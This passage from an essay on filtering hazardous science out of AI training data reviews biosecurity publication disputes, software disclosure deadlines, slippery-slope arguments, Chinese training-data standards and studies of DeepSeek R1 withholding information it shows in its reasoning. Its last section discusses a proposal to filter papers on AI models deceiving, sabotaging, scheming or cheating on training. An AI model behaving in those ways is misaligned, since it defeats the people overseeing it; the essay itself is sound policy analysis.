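General tests also favour facts that appear in many documents, which a filter is less likely to remove completely. If a filter drops half of a field's documents at random, a fact that appears in only one document has a 1 in 2 chance of disappearing from the training data, while a fact that appears in 20 has a chance of (1/2)^20, or about 1 in a million. College exams mostly cover facts found in every textbook, while specialists rely on results from a few papers. Papers that report the same specialised result tend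 to use the same technical terms, so a real filter is likely to remove them together rather than at random.

Averages can then make a serious local loss look trivial. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, ten of them about viral vectors, and that filtering reduces a model's accuracy on those ten from 80% to the 25% that guessing would give. The overall score falls by:

(10 × 55) / 1,000 = 0.55 percentage points

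A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Rathi and Radford's filtered models showed a much larger one. They lost nearly all measurable medical knowledge but scored normally on the humanities and on science outside biology and medicine, so no one could have detected the loss from those scores alone.

Tests on small models can also understate how much legitimate science a filter removes. The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored only about 11 points above guessing on the completion test, so it probably had little specialist virology knowledge to lose. A leading commercial model has far more, so its users could lose more from the same filter, as happened with the larger protein models.

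### A test that would show the loss

A better experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether their developers filtered the training data. Both would need to be large enough that the unfiltered one could answer specialist questions well. Scientists in neighbouring fields, such as gene therapy, vaccine development and plant pathology, would write questions based on problems they had recently faced, then grade the models' written answers without knowing which model had produced them. The developers would report results for each field separately.

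Some of the questions should describe a problem without naming the method that solves it. A gene therapist might ask how to deliver a gene to cells that no longer divide, and the graders would check whether the model suggests a suitable viral vector. This would test whether filtering removes useful results that scientists don't know to look for, the loss that matters most to the open-science case. The researchers could then repeat the test with a search tool. If the filtered model then did as well as the unfiltered one, users could make up for most of the loss themselves. If it still did worse, that would weaken the defence that missing papers can be supplied to the model.

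Specialists should also inspect a random sample of what the filter removed. With 1,000 removed documents from a single field, they could estimate to within about three percentage points what share were harmless, and they could do so without publishing a list of documents that might help people misuse the research. They would need a separate sample of the field's whole literature to estimate how much of it the filter had removed.

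Part of this work could begin now, because O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered versions of their model. Comparing them would give scientists in the affected fields their first direct measure of how much less useful filtering makes a model to them, though the results would probably understate the loss in larger models.

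## What earlier disputes over dangerous publications show

AI developers began filtering hazardous science out of training data only recently, so nobody has seen its effects over decades. Scientists, journals and governments have argued for much longer about whether to publish particular dangerous findings. Some of those disputes ended in full publication and others with details withheld, so they give some idea of the drawbacks of each choice.

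### The American rule: publish or classify

US policy on restricting scientific publication goes back to the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology through American universities and conferences. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied the problem. In its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, the panel concluded that open university research accounted for only a small part of the leakage. It thought the country would be safer staying ahead in science than keeping its science secret. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted, classifying work of obvious military value, and setting mild conditions for a narrow grey area between the two.

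Three years later the Reagan administration promised, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. To keep such research secret, the government must normally classify it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, describe the result as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between unless officials invoke export controls. Classification is rarely practical for a finished biology paper, because the scientists did the work in an ordinary laboratory and have often discussed it with colleagues.

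The directive limits only the US government. It doesn't require journals to print a paper or companies to teach its contents to a model. Critics of hazard filtering can cite the directive as a precedent for openness, but they can't claim that developers violate it.

### Two papers that journals printed in full

In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that a similar change could make smallpox resistant to existing vaccines. The paper still appeared in full. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government considered publication safer, largely because another team might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

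Scientists disagreed about whether that was right. Some thought information about manipulating such viruses could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution argued that the team could have predicted the result and should never have attempted the experiment. Others were grateful for the warning that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. If the result was predictable, secrecy would have given little protection against capable scientists, but they would also have learned less from its publication.

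Later in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Concern about biological research grew, and in 2005 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. One of its first cases was a paper in *Science* on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 to 100 million people. The board unanimously supported publication. Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor, wrote that he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise".

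Evans and colleagues cite that remark as evidence against leaving such decisions to scientists and publishers, since Kennedy was ready to overrule the experts the government had chosen to assess the danger. The remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because the board had agreed with Kennedy and he never had to answer a detailed warning.

### The H5N1 ferret studies

The best-documented dispute began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers usually use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

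H5N1 did not spread between people, but it had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* records that the virologist Peter Palese thought this figure overstated the death rate because doctors counted only severe cases.

In November 2011 the NSABB advised both journals to publish the main findings but leave out the details that others would need to repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need should still receive the omitted details, as *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

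After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, and it met again at the end of March. The members questioned both authors, studied unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified briefing. This time they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

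NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near future. They also thought the information could improve the monitoring of viruses in birds and people, and that withholding it might damage cooperation with the countries where H5N1 was circulating. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They doubted that health officials could make much use of it soon, since viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and focusing on the laboratory mutations might distract from more important ones.

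Ken Berns, a member of the board, also gave a practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said redaction had failed because there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The board called for such a mechanism in its March findings.

The reversal supports letting authors respond during a review. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka believed the members changed their minds partly because they came to understand the value of his work for public health. The reversal doesn't prove that the first advice was wrong, because the board was judging revised papers with more information.

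The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export of sensitive technology and required a licence before he could send the revised version to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015, ruling that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the outcome because it already had the licence. Whether European export rules cover such papers remained unsettled.

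### Advice that bound nobody

The NSABB was deliberately limited to giving advice. In 2004 the US National Research Council accepted some case for government censorship of dual-use biology, but it thought censorship would slow useful research and preferred to rely on scientists' own restraint. In 2007 the NSABB proposed a system of oversight. Successive administrations gave no official response until the H5N1 dispute broke out more than four years later, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

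A March 2012 policy allowed agencies to classify risky research or ask its authors for "voluntary redaction". In 2016 the board noted that the government could not impose redaction on a publication it did not own or control. No US court had to rule on any of these biology papers, though courts had ruled on the government's earlier attempts to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb and to control the export of encryption software.

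Evans and colleagues criticize this model because they doubt the board's independence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of the research in question, coordinated the board and could shape its membership. In 2014 the NIH dismissed the board's founding members just as worries about laboratory accidents were growing. Evans and colleagues would separate the reviewers from the funders and set a stricter test for suppressing information than for refusing to fund a project. To suppress a result, an authority would have to show that it had a compelling purpose, that the restriction was narrow and that no milder measure would do.

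Imperiale and Casadevall, who both served on the board for nine years, are more concerned about the journals. Editors often have to decide alone. The official definition of dangerous research depends on what someone can "reasonably" anticipate, and most scientists, reviewers and editors are not able to make that risk assessment. If a journal refuses a paper, its authors can still post it on a preprint server without peer review.

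Developers who filter training data have much the same problem as those editors, on a far larger scale. Pannu's complaint that developers exclude viral data without expert guidance is close to one a journal editor might have made in 2011.

### Authors who held back details

In 2013, scientists reported a botulinum toxin that seemed to resist all the available antitoxins. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and a competent person with the genetic sequence could have made this one by standard methods. The scientists asked to publish without the sequence, though no government had ordered them to withhold it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed and promised to keep the data confidential until an antidote was available.

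The secrecy also stopped other laboratories from checking the claim or starting work on a treatment. When some of them obtained the bacterial strain, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin after all, and the sequence appeared in June 2015. The secrecy had therefore delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it seemed. The original worry still had some basis. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, antitoxins neutralised the new toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they did the standard toxins.

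Evans and colleagues find this kind of secrecy easier to defend than the proposed redaction of the H5N1 papers, because the researchers who withheld the sequence said they would release it once someone had developed an antidote. But withholding it reduced the number of people who could develop one.

The best-known case in chemistry involves AI. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small American company set its drug-design software to look for toxic molecules, as an exercise for a Swiss conference on weapons control. In under six hours the program proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted would be more toxic. The scientists made none of them. They published the general result as a warning but held back details of the molecules.

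In Bostrom's terms, the scientists withheld the data hazard and released the idea hazard. Anyone who read the paper learned that such a search was possible, and a skilled chemist with similar software could try to repeat it. The list might also have been less dangerous than it sounds, because the compounds' toxicity was predicted, not tested, and making an unfamiliar compound takes skill and materials. Withholding the list hardly hindered other researchers, since few people need a list of poisons that nobody has made, but it probably gave only modest protection.

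### How software researchers settled on deadlines

Computer security researchers had a similar argument about flaws in software, and they reached a more stable answer. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, people who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the software's maker or to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passed reports on to the makers. Many makers took months to fix the flaw, or never did. They had little reason to hurry, since the public didn't know about the problem.

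Some researchers responded with full disclosure. From 1993 they posted detailed descriptions of flaws on Bugtraq, an open mailing list, often before a fix existed. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that embarrassment would make the companies fix it. Opponents replied that the researchers were arming criminals who could never have found the flaws themselves.

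Evidence emerged for both sides. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. But the Slammer worm, which infected at least 75,000 computers in January 2003, was built on demonstration code that a security researcher had published the year before. Microsoft had released a patch about six months before the attack, but many users had not installed it.

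The compromise is now called coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline. The maker prepares a repair, and both then publish. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day one in 2014. Project Zero later began waiting 30 days after a timely repair before publishing technical details, so that users had time to install the repair.

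A deadline works because it puts pressure on whoever benefits from silence, and because somebody can remove the danger in the meantime. Biology seldom meets the second condition, because nobody can update people's immune systems the way a company can repair millions of computers within days. The botulinum case came closest, because the journal was waiting for an antidote.

Under this compromise, security researchers publish most flaws after a repair exists, so that defenders can learn from them. A developer who removed this literature from a model's training data would be withholding material that the field had already decided to release. Slammer shows that old flaws can still endanger people who don't install repairs, but security researchers have knowingly accepted that risk.

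### From controlling papers to controlling experiments

After 2012, the focus of US policy shifted from publication to the experiments themselves. In 2014, government laboratories mishandled live anthrax, discovered forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made people more afraid of a laboratory leak than of terrorists using published research. That October, the government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

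The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing such proposals one by one. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the rules from the H5N1 dispute to a wider policy of May 2024. Under a principle in the first of these rules, from 2013, scientists could create a dangerous virus only if it might also arise naturally. Otherwise, the research would protect people from a threat that it had itself created. The 2024 policy dropped that principle, which Epstein considers a serious omission.

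The 2024 policy did not last long. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and promised new rules within months. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines passed without any. On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) approved rules that replaced all the policies since 2012. They prohibit federal funding for research that would produce any of seven outcomes in a biological agent, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if it could seriously harm society. An independent board will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

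In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay in favour of restriction, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) concludes that the ban covers both the H5N1 ferret experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 virus. The government would therefore no longer fund research that its advisers once voted to publish.

The new policy does little to restrict publication directly. Its drafters suggest only that journals "could consider" stricter review, and the ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, describes it as not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research. But the policy's definition of serious harm includes information hazards, so a project could lose its funding partly because of what people would learn from it.

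The policy also does not address hazard filtering. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building biological models, unless a country or organisation on a US list of concern is involved. An interagency group will monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

Scientists have given the policy a mixed reception. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks agencies could apply it too permissively or too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warns that the policy's broad categories will hamper the response to outbreaks. The effects already visible include 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 and that remain suspended, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half concern tuberculosis,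 which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, so it is too early to tell how many such projects will resume.

The rules also miss a large part of the field because they are tied to federal funding. Government now supplies less than half of the funding for the life sciences, according to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity*. In 2018, scientists reported synthesizing horsepox, another relative of smallpox, with money from a pharmaceutical company.

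### How a redaction differs from a filter

The table sets hazard filtering beside the earlier cases.

| Case | Who decided | What they withheld, and from whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | The authors and journal; the Australian government considered publication safer | Nothing | Work on smallpox drugs; no known misuse |
| 1918 influenza, 2005 | *Science*, with the NSABB's support | Nothing | No known misuse |
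| H5N1, 2011–12 | The journals and authors, after advice from the NSABB; a Dutch licence for one paper | Both whole papers, from the public, during the dispute | Publication in 2012; a year's pause in research |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The authors and journal | The genetic sequence, from the public and most scientists, until 2015 | Slower checking; an existing antitoxin worked |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | The authors | Details of the molecules, from the public | No known misuse |
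| Software flaws | The finder and the software's maker | The flaw, from the public, usually for weeks or months | A repair in most cases, then publication |
| Hazard filtering | The AI developer | Whole documents, from the model; the public can still read them | Few measured effects on users |

In each earlier case, the people deciding knew which document or flaw they were discussing. The NSABB reviewed two manuscripts, heard from the authors, gave reasons and published its outvoted members' arguments. Even so, 18 experts with access to classified information split 12 to 6 on one of the manuscripts. When a classifier scores a paper like that just above its threshold, the developer's software drops it, and nobody learns that experts might have disagreed.

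Nobody could review every document a filter removes the way the board reviewed the H5N1 papers. O'Brien and colleagues removed roughly 35 million documents from their main collection. At one minute per document, a single reviewer working around the clock would need more than 66 years. Experts could at most check samples, along with the filter's categories and threshold.

Filtering a paper out of a model's training data has one large advantage over redacting it, since the paper stays public. Other laboratories could not check the botulinum result without the sequence, but they could still read and test a botulinum paper that a developer had filtered out.

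According to Berns, redaction failed in 2012 because nobody had a way to give the details to some people and keep them from others. But the developer of a closed model could give trusted users access to what it had filtered out.

### How much harm the record shows

No public evidence connects the mousepox, 1918, H5N1 or botulinum papers to an attack. Imperiale and Casadevall noted in 2018 that the new biological attacks people had feared after 2001 had not happened. Investigators attributed the anthrax letters to someone inside a US government laboratory, who would have had little need for journals to learn about anthrax.

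This is reassuring, but less so than it seems, because defenders of removal are concerned with rare disasters. Suppose that open publication of dangerous biology carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The probability of getting through the 25 years since the mousepox paper without one would be:

0.999^25 ≈ 97.5%

If the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 100, the probability of 25 years without one would still be about 78%. Such a record is therefore consistent with both a negligible risk and one large enough to justify filtering. It is evidence against the most alarming views, because with a yearly chance of 1 in 5 the probability would be only 0.4%. For almost all of that period, however, anyone who wanted to use a technical paper had to understand it without a capable model's help.

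In software, by contrast, the harm from publication is well documented, as in the case of Slammer. Attacks on computers are common and investigators can often trace the code, so researchers can observe the effects of disclosure.

Withholding biology research has done less harm than people feared from publishing it, but the harm is easier to see. Withholding delayed the correction of the botulinum finding by more than a year. The H5N1 dispute held up two papers for months and stopped a line of research for a year, though scientists chose to pause that research themselves. No one has shown that any of these delays caused deaths. Imperiale and Casadevall mention surveys suggesting that young scientists may avoid the field because of the endless controversy.

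Public quarrels have also done harm. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme, and Japan concluded from the international ban on such weapons in the 1920s that they were worth having. A late, well-publicised attempt to suppress a paper can backfire by drawing attention to the danger, as Bostrom described.

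Defenders of filtering can fairly use that point, because a filter that works in bulk doesn't draw attention to any single paper. They can also point out that responsible scientists have sometimes withheld details. But those scientists held back a sequence or a list of molecules and published the rest, whereas many filters drop the whole document. These precedents support narrow removal much better than they support removing everything that mentions a pathogen.

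Critics can fairly conclude that first judgements about danger are unreliable. The botulinum researchers overestimated the threat, and the NSABB withdrew its advice on H5N1 within about four months. But six members of the board still objected to one paper at the end, so these cases don't show that the danger is always exaggerated. Critics can ask developers for a way to find and correct mistakes, which the scientists in these disputes had. As the practice in software suggests, a developer could give each exclusion an expiry date, so that it lapses with the next model unless someone can still give a reason for it.

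## Whether hazard filters lead to wider removal of content

Someone can accept that a filter for weapons science is justified and still oppose building it because of the precedent it would set. Critics who make this objection expect the filter to make it cheaper, more acceptable or legally easier to remove other content later, such as political history or research that embarrasses a company.

The objection is that filtering hazardous content makes wider removal more likely. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), uses "slippery slope" for any decision that someone may like but that ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about" a decision that person opposes. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers have a 30% chance of removing political content within ten years if nobody builds weapons filters, and a 33% chance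 if somebody does. The filters would then account for three of the 33 percentage points of risk.

Defenders of hazard filters can reply that a recipe for nerve agents is clearly different from a political pamphlet. Volokh considers this irrelevant, because the people who recognize that difference now may not be the ones who later decide what to remove. A biosecurity team that would never remove a history book could hand its software to executives or officials who would.

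### Three routes from one removal to another

Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He describes six ways this could happen, including changed attitudes, political momentum and people ignoring small steps. He finds only two fairly plausible in this case, and neither depends on anyone changing their mind about guns. The government would know from the registry whose houses to search, and registration could give the police legal grounds for searching them.

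He illustrates the cost route with street cameras. In his example, 20% of voters oppose all police cameras, 20% want cameras but no face recognition or stored recordings, and 60% want all three. However, 30% of the last two groups would vote no because of the expense.

support for basic cameras: (20% + 60%) × 0.7 = 56%

support for the full system, starting from nothing: 60% × 0.7 = 42%

support for the full system once the cameras are up: 60%

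Voters reject the full system if they consider it first, but readily approve it after they have paid for the cameras. Those who wanted only basic cameras helped bring about a result they opposed.

An AI developer's equivalent of the cameras is software that scores every document, staff who know how to label examples, and tests that measure what a model has lost. Experience with one filter can also make further filtering more or less likely. Volokh notes that if a first step fails badly, people become more sceptical of the next. Jerry Wei's account of Anthropic's disappointing results with weapons filters could discourage other developers from filtering anything else.

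The acceptability route depends on people inferring what is right from what is already allowed. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. He expects the effect to be stronger when a question seems complex and few people have firm views on it, which is true of training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that the effect also depends on why people think the first decision was made. People who conclude from weapons filters that a company may drop whatever it considers harmful would accept much more removal than people who conclude only that it may act to prevent mass death.

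On the legal route, the first decision triggers another rule or gives judges a principle to extend.

| Route | What a critic would have to show |
|---|---|
| Cheaper | Someone reused a hazard filter's software, labels or staff on other content, and would not have paid to start from nothing |
| More acceptable | People who learn about weapons filters become more willing to accept other removals |
| Legally easier | A court, regulator or legislature relied on a rule about hazardous content when it extended removal to something else |

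Volokh wanted to include case studies but found it too hard to show that one legal change had caused another. The same difficulty affects every case below.

He also describes slippery slopes that begin when a rule is too hard to apply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives an example that led towards more freedom. The US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the exception that lets governments ban obscenity, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to administer. Hazard filters would probably slide towards removing more. Careful classification takes computation and expert time, and O'Brien and colleagues used only a blocklist on their main text. A developer that gave up on fine distinctions in biology would remove more of it, even if no one had decided that more of it was dangerous.

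### What a censor can do at each stage

Ball and Hackemann make the most developed version of the objection for AI. They argue that methods for making models safe can serve any purpose, so improving them also improves a censor's tools. They limit the word "misuse" to uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decisions, so that it doesn't cover every disputed restriction.

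They compare controls on a model at three stages: pretraining, later training in which developers teach it to follow instructions and preferences, and run time.

| | Pretraining filtering | Later training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The model's parameters | The running system |
| Computation | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
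| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making changes | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The controls that are easiest to apply have led to the most visible abuses. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone soon changed, apparently through edits to its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. Some of the edits also led Grok to praise Hitler. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

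Ball and Hackemann distinguish two tools for removing content at the pretraining stage. Keyword lists can remove particular facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. They think classifiers are becoming easier to use as language models improve, and they cite Anthropic's weapons experiment as support. This citation is the closest link they draw between hazard filtering and censorship. It shows that the technique is spreading, but none of their cases involves a censor taking over a weapons filter.

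They also describe how removing content can affect models whose developers did not choose to remove it. Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the available text in that script comes largely from China's government-controlled internet. A hazard filter's effects could spread the same way if a developer published its filtered data and others trained models on it.

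Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue. They propose that developers disclose their data and methods, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build broad tests for suppressed information, which would work even without a developer's cooperation. They also want many competing models, and education that helps users recognise censorship. They call on researchers to admit how their own work could be misused, which applies directly to people who publish filtering methods.

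The paper answers critics from both sides, including some libertarians who would abandon these safeguards altogether. They point out that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous instructions. They also value jailbreaks as insurance against censorship, much as people under repressive governments value software that gets around internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann reply that models without safeguards have already harmed people and could help criminals and terrorists. Pretraining filtering does make jailbreaks less useful as insurance against censorship.

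Other critics think the danger is exaggerated because governments can simply ban a model and democracies have laws against abuse. Ball and Hackemann accept that such laws help where states are willing and able to enforce them, but many countries have no comparable laws. They add that US constitutional limits on government would not necessarily stop a private company from manipulating its own model.

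### Political screening of training data in China

China offers the clearest example of political filtering before training. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment before public release and content consistent with "core socialist values", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The current technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since 1 November 2025. Before collecting data from a website or other source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source, which excludes its harmless pages too. The provider checks again after collection, then filters everything that remains.

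An assessor then tests the filtered data in two ways. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must pass. A provider can therefore pass without removing every forbidden document, since a sample of 4,000 text items can include up to 160 bad ones.

The standard also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. It covers 17 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist values and nine concerning discrimination. The minimums for each risk add up to only a quarter of the list:

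(8 × 200) + (9 × 100) = 2,500 keywords

The provider can choose the other 7,500. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, by comparison, had about 6,000 terms.

The risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and violating privacy. None of the 31 risks in the full catalogue mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though its clauses on terrorism, national security and illegal content could cover some of that material. Political control was therefore part of China's definition of safety from the beginning, not a later extension of a narrow weapons filter. The draft of a companion standard on training data also treated criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

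It is unclear how strictly officials apply the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the standard as recommended, although officials use it when companies register their services. The editors of the English translation doubt that the strictest measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

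Chinese rules cover a model's answers as well as its training data. According to Ball and Hackemann, the regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The standard also limits refusals by requiring a model to answer at least 500 test questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The model has to give acceptable answers, which gives the company a reason to control what the model learns.

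Tests of DeepSeek R1, a leading model, suggest that it retained much of the information it left out of its answers. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in early 2025 to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. R1 returned an error or nothing for 12 topics. For another 72, the reasoning it wrote before answering contained at least one of the topic's words, but the answer contained none. R1 could have copied those words from the question, so this measure alone is weak evidence that it retained the information. But the researchers also found that sensitive information often appeared in the reasoning and was missing from the answer. They detected no such censorship for topics in technology and science.

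*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the behaviour also persists across languages and in other models trained to imitate R1, which suggests that DeepSeek built it in during training. Together, the findings point to later training as an important tool in this model's censorship. DeepSeek appears to have used it as an alternative to removing the knowledge. These tests were done before the current standard came into force, so newer models may depend more on filtered data.

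### How a British blocking system acquired new uses

Britain provides better evidence that a tool built for one purpose can be used for another. The internet provider BT used a system called Cleanfeed to block websites showing child sexual abuse. Film studios wanted BT to block Newzbin2, a site that helped its members reassemble pirated films and whose operators had moved beyond the reach of British courts. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to block the site with the same technology, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. JIPLP's *NewzBin2* (2011) reports that the judge rejected all five of BT's objections, including that its customers were using Newzbin2, not BT's service, to infringe copyright.

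Then, in 2014, the High Court ordered five internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods. Parliament had expressly provided for such orders in copyright cases but not in trade mark cases, and SCL's *New Kid on the Blocking Order* (2014) describes the order as a novel remedy that extended the court's existing power. The Court of Appeal upheld the order two years later, according to SCL's *Blocking Injunctions and Trade Marks* (2016).

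The two steps followed different routes. Cleanfeed gave BT a working way to block Newzbin2, which fits the cost route. But the court's power to order the block came from a copyright law based on a 2001 European directive. The studios might therefore have won even if BT had needed to build a system from scratch, though having one already probably made the order seem less burdensome. In the move from copyright to trade marks, judges instead extended one kind of blocking order to another kind of claim.

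This history also shows that people can slow this kind of expansion. The Open Rights Group intervened in the trade mark case, and the court accepted that its test must include safeguards against abuse. Open Rights Group's *Cartier v ISPs* adds that the court agreed blocking orders should expire. At each stage, a judge heard arguments from a company that did not want to block the site. An AI developer can filter another subject without anyone having to argue against it.

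### A blocklist for obscenity and an order about bias

A filter can also remove more than its designers intended. Google researchers built a collection of web text called C4 and dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including harmless pages that mentioned sexual orientation.

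That result did not require anyone at Google to intend it, and no later official extended the list, so the case is evidence about crude filters rather than precedent. It still bears on precedent because outsiders found the damage only by examining the collection after its release. If a developer keeps its data secret, it could widen a filter on purpose, and outsiders would have trouble telling that from an error.

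Political pressure on models also exists in democracies. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Ball and Hackemann cite the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about those subjects from their models.

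The order applies to what federal agencies buy and does not call for removing documents from training data. Its supporters would say that it opposes built-in bias. But it shows that an elected government may use its spending to influence what models say about politics, and a developer with one model for all customers may find it easiest to change that model for everyone. The objection is more plausible if people with political aims are interested in tools for influencing what models say, and the order is evidence that they are. But the order did not grow out of hazard filtering, and a critic would also have to show that hazard filters lead to wider removal.

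### From weapons to papers about AI

Chen and colleagues, who built a hazard filter, make the clearest proposal to extend one. At the end of their post on weapons filtering, they suggest removing AI research papers that describe how a model could effectively deceive people, sabotage work, scheme, or cheat on its training objective, as well as documents that encourage such behaviour. A model can sometimes act on information that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt, so they hope that a model trained without these papers would be less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it.

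This filter would differ from a weapons filter in purpose as well as subject, because it would limit what the model does on its own rather than what users can do with it. The papers are also central to research on AI safety. People who study deceptive models might want an AI assistant that can answer questions about the literature, and a filtered one would have been trained on less of it.

Changing a filter's target would be fairly easy. Chen and colleagues based several of their classifiers on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. To filter another subject, they could write a new description and generate new test examples. Rathi and Radford have already shown that the methods work across subjects by testing theirs on medicine, as have Glarou and Jaggi.

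The suggestion is only one sentence about future work, and no experiment supports it. Its aim is safety, so people who worry mainly about political censorship may not mind it. Defenders of open science have more reason to worry, because the same team proposed filtering a second field of published research before anyone had measured how much the first filter hindered scientists.

### How well the replies hold up

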